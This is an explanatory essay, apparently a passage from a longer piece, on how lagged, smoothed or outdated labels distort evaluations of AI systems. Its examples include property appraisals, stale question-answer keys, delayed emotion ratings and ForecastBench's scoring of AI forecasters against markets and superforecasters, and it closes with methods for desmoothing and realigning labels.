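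A valuation model tested on appraisals faces the same problem. If its inputs include the last appraisal, it can score well by staying close to that value. Developers can check for this by comparing the model with a rule that repeats the previous appraisal, and by reporting errors separately for periods when prices moved quickly. They can also test the model on buildings that later sold, though these may not be typical, and sale prices are noisy estimates too. Appraisals remain informative if the evaluator corrects for the lag, as Geltner (1991) argued in *Smoothing in Appraisal-Based Returns*.

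### Answer keys that never adjust

An answer key is a label with α = 0, so a system that learned the old answers gets full credit for them.

Jiang and colleagues measured this effect on five question sets released between 2017 and 2023. They selected the questions whose answers can change over time and compared the answer key with answers found by web search in July 2025 and with the answers of eight language models. They report that the key was out of date for 24% to 64% of these questions. Models gave the current answer but were marked wrong on 7.6% to 24.1% of them, depending on the model and question set.

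Both ends of the 24% to 64% range are doubtful. The 64% is for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. When the key and the web disagree on such a question, a model's answer matches exactly one of them, so the share of questions on which a model matches only one source should equal the share that is out of date. Calculated from the paper's other results, that share is between 26% and 30% for all eight models. The 24% is for Natural Questions, where GPT-4o-mini matched only one source on 35% of questions, so the true figure should be at least 35%. Both doubtful figures are identical to Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy against the web on the same question sets, which suggests a copying error. The figures for the other three sets, from 28% to 37%, fit the rest of the results to within about a point.

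A model can lose much of the credit it deserves when the answer key is outdated. On the time-sensitive part of Natural Questions, GPT-4o-mini gave the current answer 37% of the time, and about two-thirds of those answers disagreed with the key. An outdated key can also reverse the ranking of two models. On BoolQ's time-sensitive questions, Qwen2.5-14B matched the web more often than Llama-3.1-8B did (64% against 58%) but matched the key less often (59% against 70%). Llama-3.1-8B lost credit for current answers on 8% of the questions and gained credit for outdated answers on 20%.

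The effect on a whole benchmark is smaller, because time-sensitive questions make up only 2% to 20% of each set. The largest loss of credit was about 4.5 points, for GPT-4o-mini on TruthfulQA. Some of the apparent losses will come from mistakes in the web answers.

The correct answer to a BoolQ question also depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. The questions normally come with a passage from an encyclopedia, and when Jiang and colleagues included it, most models moved sharply towards the old answers. That is the right behaviour in a test of reading comprehension, and the old answers are wrong only if the evaluator wants to know what is true today.

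### Do newer tests show the same problem?

The models in that study were small or old, and none could search the web. *Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) tested some larger models, released between 2023 and early 2025, on 512 medical questions. A later review of the evidence had changed the verdict on each question to "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". Six of the eight models had a higher F1 against the outdated verdicts than against the latest ones. Llama 3.3 70B came last against the outdated verdicts and second against the latest.

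The models gave the outdated verdict on 32% to 41% of the questions, which is only weak evidence that they had memorized old verdicts, because random guessing among three options would do so on 33%. However, models could plausibly favour old findings because of their training data. Vladika and colleagues searched the training data of one open model and found that older reviews appeared more often, probably because they had had more time to spread across the web.

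Current assistants still make mistakes of this kind, but fewer. In July 2026, the trade site Search Engine World put 50 questions to 15 assistants, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and described the results in *AI Invented Zero Changes and Missed 242 Real Ones*. On the 44 questions whose answers had recently changed, the assistants were wrong about one time in six, typically because they gave the older fact. A grader using an answer key written before the changes would mark those outdated answers correct and the current ones wrong.

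Outdated answers are much rarer in some fields. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) tested models released between 2024 and 2026 on medical exam questions, then had another model, Claude Opus 5.5, check 612 of the answer keys. It found problems with 125 keys but classed only three as outdated. The check may have missed others because it concentrated on questions that divided the leading models or that every model missed. If a key and all the models shared an outdated answer, the question would be among the 1,448 that every model answered "correctly", and only 60 of those were checked.

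Evaluators can prevent some of this by dating the question. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026) gives each question an effective year and has the system interpret phrases such as "to date" as the end of that year. A correct answer key then stays correct, but the test no longer measures whether a system can give the latest answer. For undated questions, it helps to know how soon the key will need checking. *How often do Answers Change?* (Piryani, Mert and Jatowt, 2026) sorts questions by how often their answers change and by whether that rate depends on the context.

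### Reaction delays in emotion ratings

A lag of a few seconds also matters. To build test data for emotion recognition, people listen to a recording and continuously rate the speaker's arousal (from calm to excited) and valence (from negative to positive). Their ratings lag behind the speech because they need time to hear something, interpret it and adjust the rating.

Khorram, McInnis and Mower Provost (2019), in *Jointly Aligning and Predicting Continuous Emotion Annotations*, estimated this delay for recordings of French and German conversations, with six raters for each collection. They shifted the speech by different amounts and checked which shift let a simple neural network predict the ratings best. The best shifts were about 2.4 seconds for arousal and 2 seconds for valence, though anything from 2 to 3.2 seconds worked about equally well for valence. When a network learned a single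 delay itself, the learned delay was between 1.5 and 3.5 seconds in 45% to 80% of runs, depending on the recordings and the type of rating. These figures come from prediction accuracy, so they measure people's reaction times only indirectly.

Raters' delays vary, so averaging their ratings blurs the label as well as making it late. Suppose a speaker is excited for one second, and three raters register this perfectly but with delays of one, two and three seconds. Their average shows excitement at a third of its true strength for three seconds. Moving the average two seconds earlier would centre it on the right moment, but the peak would still be too low and too wide, so a system that tracked the excitement perfectly would still have a large measured error.

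Khorram and colleagues found that label delays vary with what people hear. Their network needed at least eight different delays to predict arousal well, and 16 for valence. Allowing delays of up to 7.5 seconds improved its predictions overall. For laughter, however, its predictions got worse when it could use delays longer than 2.5 seconds for arousal or 1.5 seconds for valence, probably because people recognize laughter quickly.

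The ratings also contain little fast detail. Removing all variation faster than one cycle every two seconds reduced a measure of agreement with the original ratings by less than 1%. Blurring could explain this, but so could emotions that really change slowly, and the ratings alone aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

The network scores well partly because it delays its output to match the raters' lag. A system that identified each emotion immediately would score worse on the same labels unless the evaluator first aligned the labels with the speech.

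## What does it mean to score an AI forecaster against a human crowd?

An evaluator can compare a forecast with what happened or with what a crowd of people predicted, and the two methods can rank the same forecasters in opposite orders.

Suppose an event has a true chance of 90%, and the crowd puts it at 70%. One AI system says 90% and another copies the crowd. By squared distance from the crowd, the first system scores (0.9 − 0.7)² = 0.04 and the copier scores 0, so the copier looks better. Against the outcome, each system's expected Brier score is:

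q(1 − q) + (f − q)²

Here q is the true chance and f is the forecast. The first term comes from the uncertainty of the event and is the same for every forecaster. The system that forecasts 90% has an expected score of 0.09, and the copier has an expected score of 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.13, so their ranking reverses.

Scoring against the crowd ranks two forecasts correctly when the crowd's forecast and the true chance are on the same side of the midpoint between the two forecasts. The midpoint between 90% and 70% is 80%, and the true chance is above it while the crowd's forecast is below, so the ranking is wrong. If the second system had forecast 40%, the midpoint would have been 65% and the ranking would have been correct. Scoring against a crowd can identify poor forecasters, but a forecaster that is better than the crowd will always score worse than one that copies it.

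### ForecastBench's first scoring rule

ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, asks AI systems for the probabilities of future events. Half of its questions, such as whether a country will have more riots than usual, come from databases. The other half, called market questions, come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, where people have already estimated the event's probability. Here, "price" means either a market price or a crowd forecast from one of these sites.

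*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes asking about open questions and waiting for the outcomes as the gold standard for testing AI forecasters. The wait can be long, as with a market question on whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) therefore scored open market questions against the previous day's crowd forecast and switched to the outcome once it was known, on the reasoning that crowd forecasts tend to approach the truth as the resolution date gets closer.

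In the example, this would eventually help. If the crowd moves from 70% to 85%, the system that said 90% scores 0.0025 and the one that copied the crowd's 70% scores 0.0225. But the copier scores better until the crowd reaches 80%, which could take years on a question about 2030.

The original rules were also lenient toward systems that gave no answer, because ForecastBench filled in any missing forecast for a market question with the crowd forecast. Karger and colleagues accepted that this might seem too generous, but they did not want teams to gain an advantage just by collecting prices from the websites.

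Neither rule seems to apply any longer. The best evidence is *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's code and published data. ForecastBench's human comparison group consists of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, who answered 90 market questions in July 2024. Dominus reproduced their published market score of 75.6 using only the 57 questions that had been resolved by August 2026, a match that would be unlikely if the other 33 still counted. Missing forecasts now count as 50%.

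### Using the market to measure difficulty

Forecasters who answer different questions are hard to compare, because some questions are easier than others. GPT-4.5, for example, came out in February 2025 and has no questions in common with the superforecasters. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, introduced a score that adjusts for difficulty. For market questions, they use the market's own error as the measure of difficulty:

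adjusted score = (forecast − outcome)² − (market price − outcome)²

A negative score means the forecaster did better than the market. In the opening example, the system that forecasts 90% has an expected adjusted score of 0.09 − 0.13 = −0.04, and the system that copies the market has 0. The better forecaster is now rewarded by 0.04 for disagreeing with the crowd, where the old rule penalized it by the same amount. The market is still the baseline, but both it and the forecaster are scored against the outcome.

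To get the published figure, ForecastBench adds back the average difficulty of all market questions and converts the result to the Brier Index:

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100

A forecaster who always says 50% gets an index of 50, and one with perfect foresight gets 100. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, by Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, at first described the index as a proper scoring rule, like the Brier score, but was corrected in March 2026. On a single question, a forecaster does best by answering 0% or 100%. This incentive to exaggerate almost disappears with ten or more independent questions. Converting scores to the index doesn't change how forecasters rank, because the scores are averaged first.

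Adding back the average difficulty means scores from different dates are not comparable. The superforecasters' market score fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts were two years old and their adjusted score stayed at −0.0173. Dominus traced the fall to the question pool, where the market's average error had risen by 37%.

The adjustment also works best if the market is equally easy to beat on every question, which it isn't. If the price is 99% and the event happens, nobody can beat the market by more than 0.0001. If the price is 50%, the possible gain is 0.25. A forecaster who happens to get more questions with prices near 50% can therefore beat the market by more. About half of ForecastBench's market questions have prices within five points of 0% or 100%. Dominus reweighted the superforecasters' questions to match the full pool, and their adjusted score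 barely changed, from −0.0173 to −0.0179. The reweighting accounts for differences in how certain the market was, but not in subject or date.

### What would a copier score?

A forecaster who submits the market price from the day forecasts are due has an adjusted score of exactly zero. On August 11, 2026, this corresponded to a Brier Index of 72.3. The price in the question set is about ten days older, so it lags behind the news and is a little less accurate, with an average Brier score of 0.084 against 0.077. Dominus calculates that submitting it unchanged would score about 70.9. The other figures in the table show how market scores compared at that time:

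| Forecasts on market questions | Brier Index |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own test models, no price shown (median) | 51.5 |
| The same models, price shown (median) | 68.1 |
| Copying the price shown | 70.9 |
| Copying the price on the due date | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters' median forecast, from July 2024 | 75.6 |
| Best system from Cassi AI | 76.6 |

Seeing the market price improved the scores of ForecastBench's own models by about 16 points, but they would have scored even better by repeating it. Some models nearly did repeat it. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given, and that it gave the exact price on 26 of 122 questions. At the time, GPT-4.5 scored better on market questions than all other models, including several newer ones.

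Dominus also tested each of 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions, resampling each entry's questions 2,000 times to estimate how much its average adjusted score could vary by chance. With so many tests, some entries will look good or bad by luck, so the analysis used a correction that keeps the expected share of false findings at 5%. After this correction, 442 entries were significantly worse than the market and none were significantly better.

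The author, Dominus, is pseudonymous, so the method needs checking against the institute's own documents. The index formula, the use of the market's error to measure difficulty and the use of a ten-day-old price all match those documents. The institute also told Dominus that the price on the due date is the appropriate reference for systems with tools. The counts are Dominus's own calculations from the public data.

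The adjusted score compares the 442 entries with the price on the due date, so Dominus's statement that they did worse than the older price they were shown is misleading. The due-date price is harder to beat, since 239 of the 273 entries on the published leaderboard scored no better than it, while 204 scored no better than the older price. This harder test is reasonable for systems that can search the web, because they can look up the latest price before submitting, but it is less fair to a model that saw only the older one.

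Two entries came close to beating the market. Without the correction for multiple tests, the p-values were 0.004 for Cassi's system and 0.017 for the superforecasters. Dominus argues that these two need no correction because other people had singled them out weeks earlier. The argument is convincing for the superforecasters, who have been the benchmark's human standard since 2024, but weaker for Cassi's system, which drew attention because it already had a high score on many of the same questions.

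### The claim of parity with superforecasters

In 2024, superforecasters clearly beat every model that Karger and colleagues tested. By July 2026, the gap had probably closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading system, from Cassi AI, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. It ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no identified AI system had done before.

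The evidence for parity is that the institute could not detect a difference in accuracy between the AI systems and the superforecasters. Its test for equal accuracy gave a p-value of 0.41 for Cassi's system and values from 0.14 to 0.16 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. A high p-value can mean that two forecasters are equally good or that the data are too noisy to separate them. The institute noted that the confidence intervals overlapped substantially and that the results fit parity better than an AI lead. It also warned that the human forecasts dated from 2024, so the comparison relies on an extrapolation that becomes less reliable with time.

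Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, replied eight days later with *Not So Fast*, which objects that the institute compared improving AI systems with a single snapshot of people who worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, from April 2026, adds that about eight people answered each question, while even the company's basic projects use 16 or more. These are good reasons to think superforecasters could do better than their ForecastBench score.

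The age of the forecasts could favor either group, because the adjusted score compares the superforecasters with the markets of 2024 and the AI systems with more recent ones. If markets have become more accurate since then, the AI systems were held to a higher standard.

Good Judgment also complains that the institute's announcement did not mention copying. Cassi's system did better than either price in the table, so copying one price cannot explain its result. But a system could improve on a price without learning anything new about the event, for instance by combining several markets or by sharpening a probability that averaging had pulled towards the middle.

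Good Judgment cites outside evidence from a *Financial Times* test on US interest rate decisions, in which an AI system matched the market but did not beat it. According to its explanations, the system had relied heavily on market-based trackers. Good Judgment contrasts this with September 2025, when its superforecasters gave a rate cut a 100% chance and the market probability was in the low 90s. The cut happened, but one success is weak evidence that the superforecasters' forecast was better. If the true chance was 92%, a forecaster who rounded it up to 100% would beat the market 92% of the time and still have a worse expected Brier score (0.080 against 0.074).

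A fairer comparison would have people and AI systems answer the same questions at the same time. The institute planned a new superforecaster round for the fall of 2026, but no results appear to be public as of early December. On November 19, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans, but the ForecastBench evidence he linked to was still the July announcement.

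The forecasting site Metaculus runs a contest in which humans and bots answer the same questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, far too little to rule out chance (p = 0.935). The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals still outscored every bot. Good Judgment would not accept this as a test of its own forecasters, because its *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* distinguishes Metaculus professionals from superforecasters, who work in teams. However, its July reply had cited the professionals' large leads over AI as evidence, and those leads had nearly disappeared by 2026.

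### Accuracy, agreement and added information

The dispute mixes three questions: how accurate a forecaster is, how closely its forecasts match the crowd's, and whether they contain information that the crowd's don't.

Suppose a set of events have even odds beforehand. The crowd's evidence points the right way 90% of the time, so it always says 90% or 10%. Of three AI systems, one copies the crowd, one has independent evidence that is just as good, and one has independent evidence that is right only 70% of the time. The table gives their expected scores, along with the Brier score of a forecast that makes the best use of both the system and the crowd:

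| System | Brier score against outcomes | Squared distance from crowd | Brier score of system and crowd combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the crowd | 0.09 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Independent, right 90% of the time | 0.09 | 0.115 | 0.055 |
| Independent, right 70% of the time | 0.21 | 0.149 | 0.084 |

The first two systems are equally accurate, but only the second is useful to someone who already knows the crowd's forecast. The third is much less accurate than the first, which copies the crowd, but it still slightly improves the combined forecast. A score based on distance from the crowd would rank the copier first and penalize the other two for differing from the crowd.

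ForecastBench's adjusted score measures accuracy. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) shows that subtracting the market's error cannot make the score measure added information. When all forecasters answer the same questions, the subtraction changes every score by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same.

To measure added information, Vaticinus Research, which develops forecasting systems, first predicts the outcomes from the market price alone. It then adds the forecaster's predictions and measures how much the fit improves, in nats, a unit of log-likelihood. In the table's example, the second system would add about 0.15 nats per question and the copier would add none.

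Over 25 ForecastBench rounds from July 2024 to May 2026, the models added an average of about 0.001 nats, and newer models did no better than older ones. Superforecasters added about 0.09 nats in the one round for which their forecasts are available. A gain of 0.09 nats raises the probability assigned to the actual outcome by about 9% on average, compared with 0.1% for the models.

The figure for the models comes mainly from standard models that ForecastBench ran itself with simple prompts. Research systems submitted by outside teams did somewhat better, but Vaticinus Research considers that evidence fragile. The measure is also too noisy to rank individual systems, so it can't establish whether Cassi's system adds information.

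The human figure is also uncertain, since it comes from 23 people and a single set of questions. The analysis appears to use the market price from the question set as its reference, and the superforecasters had about ten days after it was recorded to follow the news. Some of what they added may be information that the market price also reflected by the time their forecasts were due. But they also had a better Brier score than the newer price, at 0.083 against 0.100 on the 57 resolved questions, so fresher news is unlikely to explain their whole contribution.

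## How can smoothing and lag be undone?

An evaluator who knows how labellers smoothed a value can use algebra to recover it. Property researchers call this desmoothing and use it to estimate investment risk. Emotion researchers shift late ratings back into line with the recording, and already test AI systems against the corrected labels. Forecasting researchers push averaged probabilities away from 50%. Evaluators could also use the property formulas or adjusted crowd forecasts to score AI systems, but this is an inference from work in those fields, not an established practice.

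### Inverting the partial-adjustment model

In the partial-adjustment model, a new label is α times the true value plus 1 − α times the previous label. Solving for the true value gives:

true value = (label − (1 − α) × previous label) / α

In the earlier example, a building's value jumped from 100 to 120, α was 0.4, and the labels went from 100 to 108 and then 112.8. The formula recovers the true value from each new label:

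- (108 − 0.6 × 100) / 0.4 = 120
- (112.8 − 0.6 × 108) / 0.4 = 120

The perfect system has no error against these corrected labels, and the system that repeats the previous label has its true errors of 20 and then 12.

The same formula works for returns, the percentage changes that property researchers usually study. Key and Marcato (2007), in *Index Smoothing and the Volatility of UK Commercial Property*, a study for the Investment Property Forum, noted that correcting values is technically more exact than correcting returns, but found no significant difference in the estimated risk. Many property papers report the weight on the previous valuation instead of the weight on new evidence, so a coefficient of 0.8 in those papers is an α of 0.2 here.

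If an evaluator assumes the wrong α, the corrected labels will be wrong. The corrected value for the first label after the jump is 100 + 8/α. Assuming an α of 0.5 gives 116, which removes only part of the lag, and assuming 0.3 gives about 127, which overshoots.

The formula also needs a series of labels for the same item, but many AI datasets label each item only once. Raters may still anchor on a different item they have just seen. *Affective Priming in Emotional Annotations and its Effect on Speech Emotion Recognition* (Upadhyay, Lee and Busso, 2025) describes how people who rate emotions compare each clip with what they have just experienced. To correct for this, an evaluator would need to know the order in which each person saw the clips and check whether the earlier clip moves the next rating towards it or away from it.

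### Estimating the speed of adjustment

The oldest method estimates α from the labels' history. In 1987, Blundell and Ward assumed that the property market is efficient, meaning that past returns don't help predict the next one. Any correlation between one reported return and the next must then come from smoothing, and it equals 1 − α.

Key and Marcato report a correlation of 0.28 for annual UK returns from 1971 to 2005, which gives an α of 0.72. For monthly returns from 1987 to 2005, the correlation was 0.87, which gives an α of 0.13. Both figures can be right, because appraisers adjust further in a year than in a month. But the annual figure is imprecise because it is based on only 35 years of data. The 95% range for the correlation runs from about −0.05 to 0.61, so α could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 1.

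The assumption of an efficient market is also doubtful. Buildings are slow and expensive to trade, so their prices may keep moving in the same direction for several periods. Blundell and Ward's method treats this momentum as smoothing, which makes α too low and the corrected values too extreme.

According to Delfim and Hoesli, Geltner dropped the assumption in 1993, which let researchers model momentum separately. But α then has to be chosen another way. One option is to judge how long appraisals take to catch up. The average age of the information in a label is (1 − α)/α periods, so a lag of one year means an α of 0.5 with annual data and 0.2 with quarterly data. Other researchers choose the α that gives property a plausible level of risk, such as half the volatility of shares. Where sale prices exist, they are a better guide because they measure the market directly.

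Estimating smoothing and momentum together from the labels alone can give badly wrong results. Lizieri, Satchell and Wongwachara (2010), in *Unsmoothing Real Estate Returns*, tried this with a standard model on quarterly UK returns from 1986 to 2008. The estimates were 0.06 for α and 0.12 for momentum, the share of one quarter's true return that carries over into the next. The corrected returns had a standard deviation of 34.1%, against 3.25% for the index, and included a loss of 83% in one quarter.

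Smoothing and momentum affect the reported returns in the same way, so the model fits equally well if the two estimates are swapped. An α of 0.88 with momentum of 0.94 would match the index just as closely and give a standard deviation of about 3.3%. An evaluator needs outside evidence to choose between 3.3% and 34.1%.

### Desmoothing magnifies errors

Dividing by α enlarges any error in the labels. Suppose someone records the first label after the jump as 109 instead of 108. The corrected value is then (109 − 60)/0.4 = 122.5, which is 2.5 too high. The next corrected value is (112.8 − 0.6 × 109)/0.4 = 118.5, which is 1.5 too low. If every label contains an independent error of the same typical size, desmoothing multiplies that size by:

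√(1 + (1 − α)²) / α

The multiplier is 1.3 at α = 0.8, 2.9 at α = 0.4 and 6.4 at α = 0.2, so the labels that lag most are also the hardest to repair. If appraisers anchor on the mistaken label, the multiplier is slightly smaller, at 1/α (2.5 at α = 0.4), because the formula then removes the part of the error that they carried forward.

Desmoothing is therefore safer for averages than for single items. If appraisals of individual buildings are typically off by 5%, desmoothing at α = 0.4 raises the typical error to nearly 15%. For an average over 100 buildings with independent errors, it raises the typical error from 0.5% to about 1.5%. When the true value barely moves, there is little lag to remove, and the original labels may be more accurate than the desmoothed ones.

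### Models for other kinds of lag

Partial adjustment assumes that old information fades at a constant rate and never quite disappears. In 2004, Getmansky, Lo and Makarov proposed a more flexible model for hedge funds, in which each reported return is a weighted average of the current true return and a few earlier ones. If the weights are 50%, 30% and 20%, a true return of 20% with zero returns before and after it appears as reported returns of 10%, 6% and 4%, and then has no further effect. To recover the true returns, the evaluator works forwards from the oldest. The first is 10/0.5 = 20%, and the next is (6 − 0.3 × 20)/0.5 = 0%.

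This model suits an index that combines valuations from different dates, but it can amplify errors and keep repeating them. If appraisers value a quarter of the buildings each quarter, all four weights are 25%. An error of one point in a single reported return then produces errors of +4, −4, 0 and 0 points in the corrected returns, repeating forever. In tests on US data, Delfim and Hoesli found that the model's corrected returns still tended to vary less than returns based on sales.

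Regime-switching models let α change with market conditions. In their best-fitting version, Lizieri and colleagues estimated an α of 0.28 in normal times and 0.04 after a quarter in which UK shares fell by more than about 13%. The corrected returns had a standard deviation of 7.95%, much more believable than 34.1%. In this model, property values fell by 45% in the second half of 2008, compared with less than 20% in the index and 60% with a constant α of 0.2.

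The estimate for falling markets is based on about six quarters of data. At an α of 0.04, desmoothing multiplies independent errors by about 35. Alcock and colleagues found broadly similar results after extending the data to mid-2011, but the extended data include the same crash.

Robust filters deal with extreme values after desmoothing. Delfim and Hoesli desmoothed the US appraisal index with an α of 0.2 and got unrealistic returns around the early 1990s and 2008. This overcorrection made property look too risky and reduced its share of the best investment mix to 21%, compared with 38% when calculated from sales.

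Delfim and Hoesli's filter compares each corrected return with a typical value for the surrounding period. It pulls unlikely returns towards that value and replaces the most extreme ones with it. The filtered returns resembled the sales index much more closely, whether the researchers had used a constant α or a regime-switching model. But a filter like this treats mathematical artefacts and real crashes the same way, so it may remove the changes that the evaluator wanted to recover. Delfim and Hoesli could check their results against sale prices, which many evaluators don't have.

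### How much do the methods disagree?

Key and Marcato compared five methods on the annual UK index. They set the strength of the correction in three ways: by using the autocorrelation of the index, by leaving an autocorrelation of 0.25 in the corrected returns, and by leaving none. The table shows the standard deviation of the corrected returns for 1981 to 2005, in percent. Before correction, it was 8.4%.

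| Method | Set from the index | 0.25 left | None left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant α, one earlier return | 13.2 | 12.0 | 21.1 |
| Constant weights, two earlier returns | 7.5 | 7.5 | 11.0 |
| Risk tied to share prices | 7.6 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| α depends on the state of the market | 14.1 | 12.2 | 24.2 |
| α changes over time | 10.5 | 9.9 | 13.9 |

The results range from slightly below the index's own risk to nearly three times as high. Key and Marcato judged the simplest method, a constant α with one earlier return, to be the most robust. It was the least likely to give extreme results across different periods and data frequencies, and it required the fewest judgments from the analyst. Its results still ranged from 12.0% to 21.1% depending on those judgments.

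Key and Marcato's preferred estimate of the standard deviation is 13% to 15%, or 1.3 to 1.5 times the figure for the index. This range is plausible partly because it places property between government bonds and shares, as expected from financial theory. A preliminary index based on sales provides better evidence, with a figure of 12.5%. They also surveyed 13 leading investment firms and advisers, whose estimates averaged 13.8%. The survey adds less support than it seems to, because only one of them used anything more complex than the simplest method, so any fault in that method would affect most of the estimates.

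Gohs (2025) argues in *The Choice of Unsmoothing Coefficients for Real Estate Appreciation Indices* that researchers can hardly hope to recover historical market values. Several sources of error overlap in an index and change over time, and many proposed methods are essentially Blundell and Ward's formula. Gohs recommends working out a plausible range for quantities such as volatility instead of relying on one corrected figure.

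An evaluator of AI systems could follow the same advice by checking whether a ranking holds for every plausible α. Suppose that, for the first label after the jump, one system answers 120 and another repeats the old label of 100. If α is between 0.3 and 0.5, the corrected label is between 116 and 127, so the first system's error is at most 7 and the second's is at least 16. The first system has the smaller error for any α below 0.8, so the evaluator can rank the two without knowing α precisely, even though the exact errors remain uncertain.

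### Aligning delayed ratings

The simplest way to correct a delayed emotion rating is to shift the whole rating earlier by a constant amount. Mariooryad and Busso first measured the delay directly in *Correcting Time-Continuous Emotional Labels by Modeling the Reaction Lag of Evaluators* (2015). They picked five moments in video recordings where a person's expression clearly changed, and noted when each of six raters responded. The delay averaged 3.2 seconds for arousal and 3.5 seconds for valence, and most delays were between one and six seconds.

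They then estimated the delay automatically by finding the shift that made the ratings most informative about the speakers' facial movements. To test the estimates, they trained classifiers to sort stretches of speech by emotion. When the classifier used facial movements to choose between two combined classes of arousal and valence, its accuracy was 55.8% with unshifted labels, 63.0% with the estimated shift and 63.1% with a constant shift of three seconds. Across all the tests, the constant shift did about as well as the estimated delays, with no significant differences.

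One reason is that the estimate had no sharp peak. Shifts between three seconds and the estimated best value, usually four to six seconds, made the ratings almost equally informative. *Diagnosing Temporal Misalignment in Multichannel Time-Series Classification with Minimum Description Length* (2026), which estimates delays between sensor channels rather than human ratings, warns that a best shift other than zero may reflect noise, a repeating pattern or a flat curve instead of a real delay. Evaluators should therefore look at the results for all shifts before correcting anything.

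Averaging raters with different delays blurs the result, and a constant shift can't undo that. Shifting each person's ratings by their own delay before averaging can prevent it. In Mariooryad and Busso's estimates, the average delay for each of eight raters ranged from 2.3 to 9.8 seconds, so the blurring could be considerable. But each rater's delay has to be estimated from less data, and in their tests, using individual delays helped in some cases and not in others.

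Time warping allows for a delay that changes within a recording. It stretches some parts of a rating and compresses others until its peaks line up with those of another signal. *Generating Labels for Regression of Subjective Constructs using Triplet Embeddings* (2019) notes that researchers usually combine it with a weighted average of the raters. Warping the ratings to match one another reduces blurring but leaves any delay the raters have in common. If every rater is two seconds late, the ratings already line up with one another. To remove a shared delay, the evaluator has to align the ratings with the recording.

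Neural networks can also learn the delays. The network that Khorram and colleagues trained needed many different delays, which seems to contradict the good results from a constant shift. The results may differ because Mariooryad and Busso averaged the ratings over each stretch of speech, so small timing errors mattered little, while the network had to follow the ratings from moment to moment.

### Sharpening averaged probabilities

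Averaged forecasts are too moderate when each forecaster knows something that the others don't, as with the two who each said 90% when their combined evidence justified 98.8%. "Extremizing" an average moves it further from the middle:

sharpened probability = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

Here p is the average forecast and a is an exponent, usually greater than 1. The formula raises the odds to the power a. With an exponent of 2, odds of 7 to 3 become 49 to 9, so an average of 70% becomes 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09) = 84.5%.

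The right exponent depends on how much evidence the forecasters share. For the two forecasters who say 90%, an exponent of 2 turns odds of 9 into 81, or a probability of 98.8%. If both had seen the same evidence, 90% would already be correct and the exponent should be 1. Real crowds share much of their information, so the best exponent is usually far below the number of forecasters. If the forecasters are overconfident, their average may need no sharpening.

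The formula above treats 50% as the middle, but averaging pulls forecasts towards the base rate. In the earlier rain example, where the base rate was 20%, an average forecast of 30% should go up, yet with an exponent of 2 the formula lowers it to 15.5%. The remedy is to measure the odds relative to the base rate:

sharpened odds = base odds × (average odds / base odds)ᵃ

The average of 30% has odds of 0.43, and the base rate has odds of 0.25. An exponent of 2 gives sharpened odds of 0.73, or a probability of 42%.

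Forecasters can choose the exponent that would have worked best on questions with known outcomes. An evaluator could then use it to sharpen crowd forecasts for questions that are still open, and score AI systems against the result. The choice of exponent can determine which system scores better. Suppose the crowd forecast is 70%, one system copies it and another gives 85%. The first system has the smaller error against the original crowd forecast, but the second has the smaller error against a forecast sharpened with any exponent above about 1.5. If the true chance is 70%, sharpening the crowd forecast to 84.5% makes the label less accurate and gives the worse system the better score.

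### Smoothing the system's output instead

An evaluator can also leave the labels alone and smooth the system's output in the same way before comparing the two. After the jump to 120, a perfect system's answers of 120 and 120 become 108 and 112.8, which match the labels exactly. The copying system's answers of 100 and 108 become 100 and 103.2, which are off by 8 and 9.6. The perfect system now scores better. An error of 1 in a label still counts as 1, because the evaluator never divides by α.

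Smoothing the system's answers also hides some of its errors. With α at 0.4, independent errors that are typically 5 points shrink to 2.5, but a system that is always 5 points too high still appears to be off by 5. The comparison therefore favours erratic systems over consistently biased ones. Mixing each answer with the previous label, instead of with the system's earlier answers, avoids this. Every measured error is then exactly α times the error against the desmoothed label, so systems rank in the same order as they would after desmoothing, and label errors affect that order just as much.

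This method still depends on α. Some scoring rules tolerate small differences in timing, so the lag doesn't have to be estimated. *VUS* (2025) presents such measures for anomaly detection in time series, where conventional scores can drop to zero if a detection comes slightly before the marked period. However, a tolerant score can't distinguish well between a system that responds promptly and one that is slightly late, which matters if users need a fast response.

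### Choosing a correction without favouring the system

A correction isn't a fair test if the evaluator chooses α to suit the system. After the jump, the first corrected label is 100 + 8/α, so an α of 0.4 makes an output of 120 look perfect, and an α of 0.2 does the same for 140. The evaluator can make any output of 108 or more look perfect by choosing the right α. Testing over more periods limits this freedom. With an α of 0.2, for example, the next corrected label is 132, so a system that still outputs 140 is off by 8. But the evaluator can still pick the α with the smallest total error.

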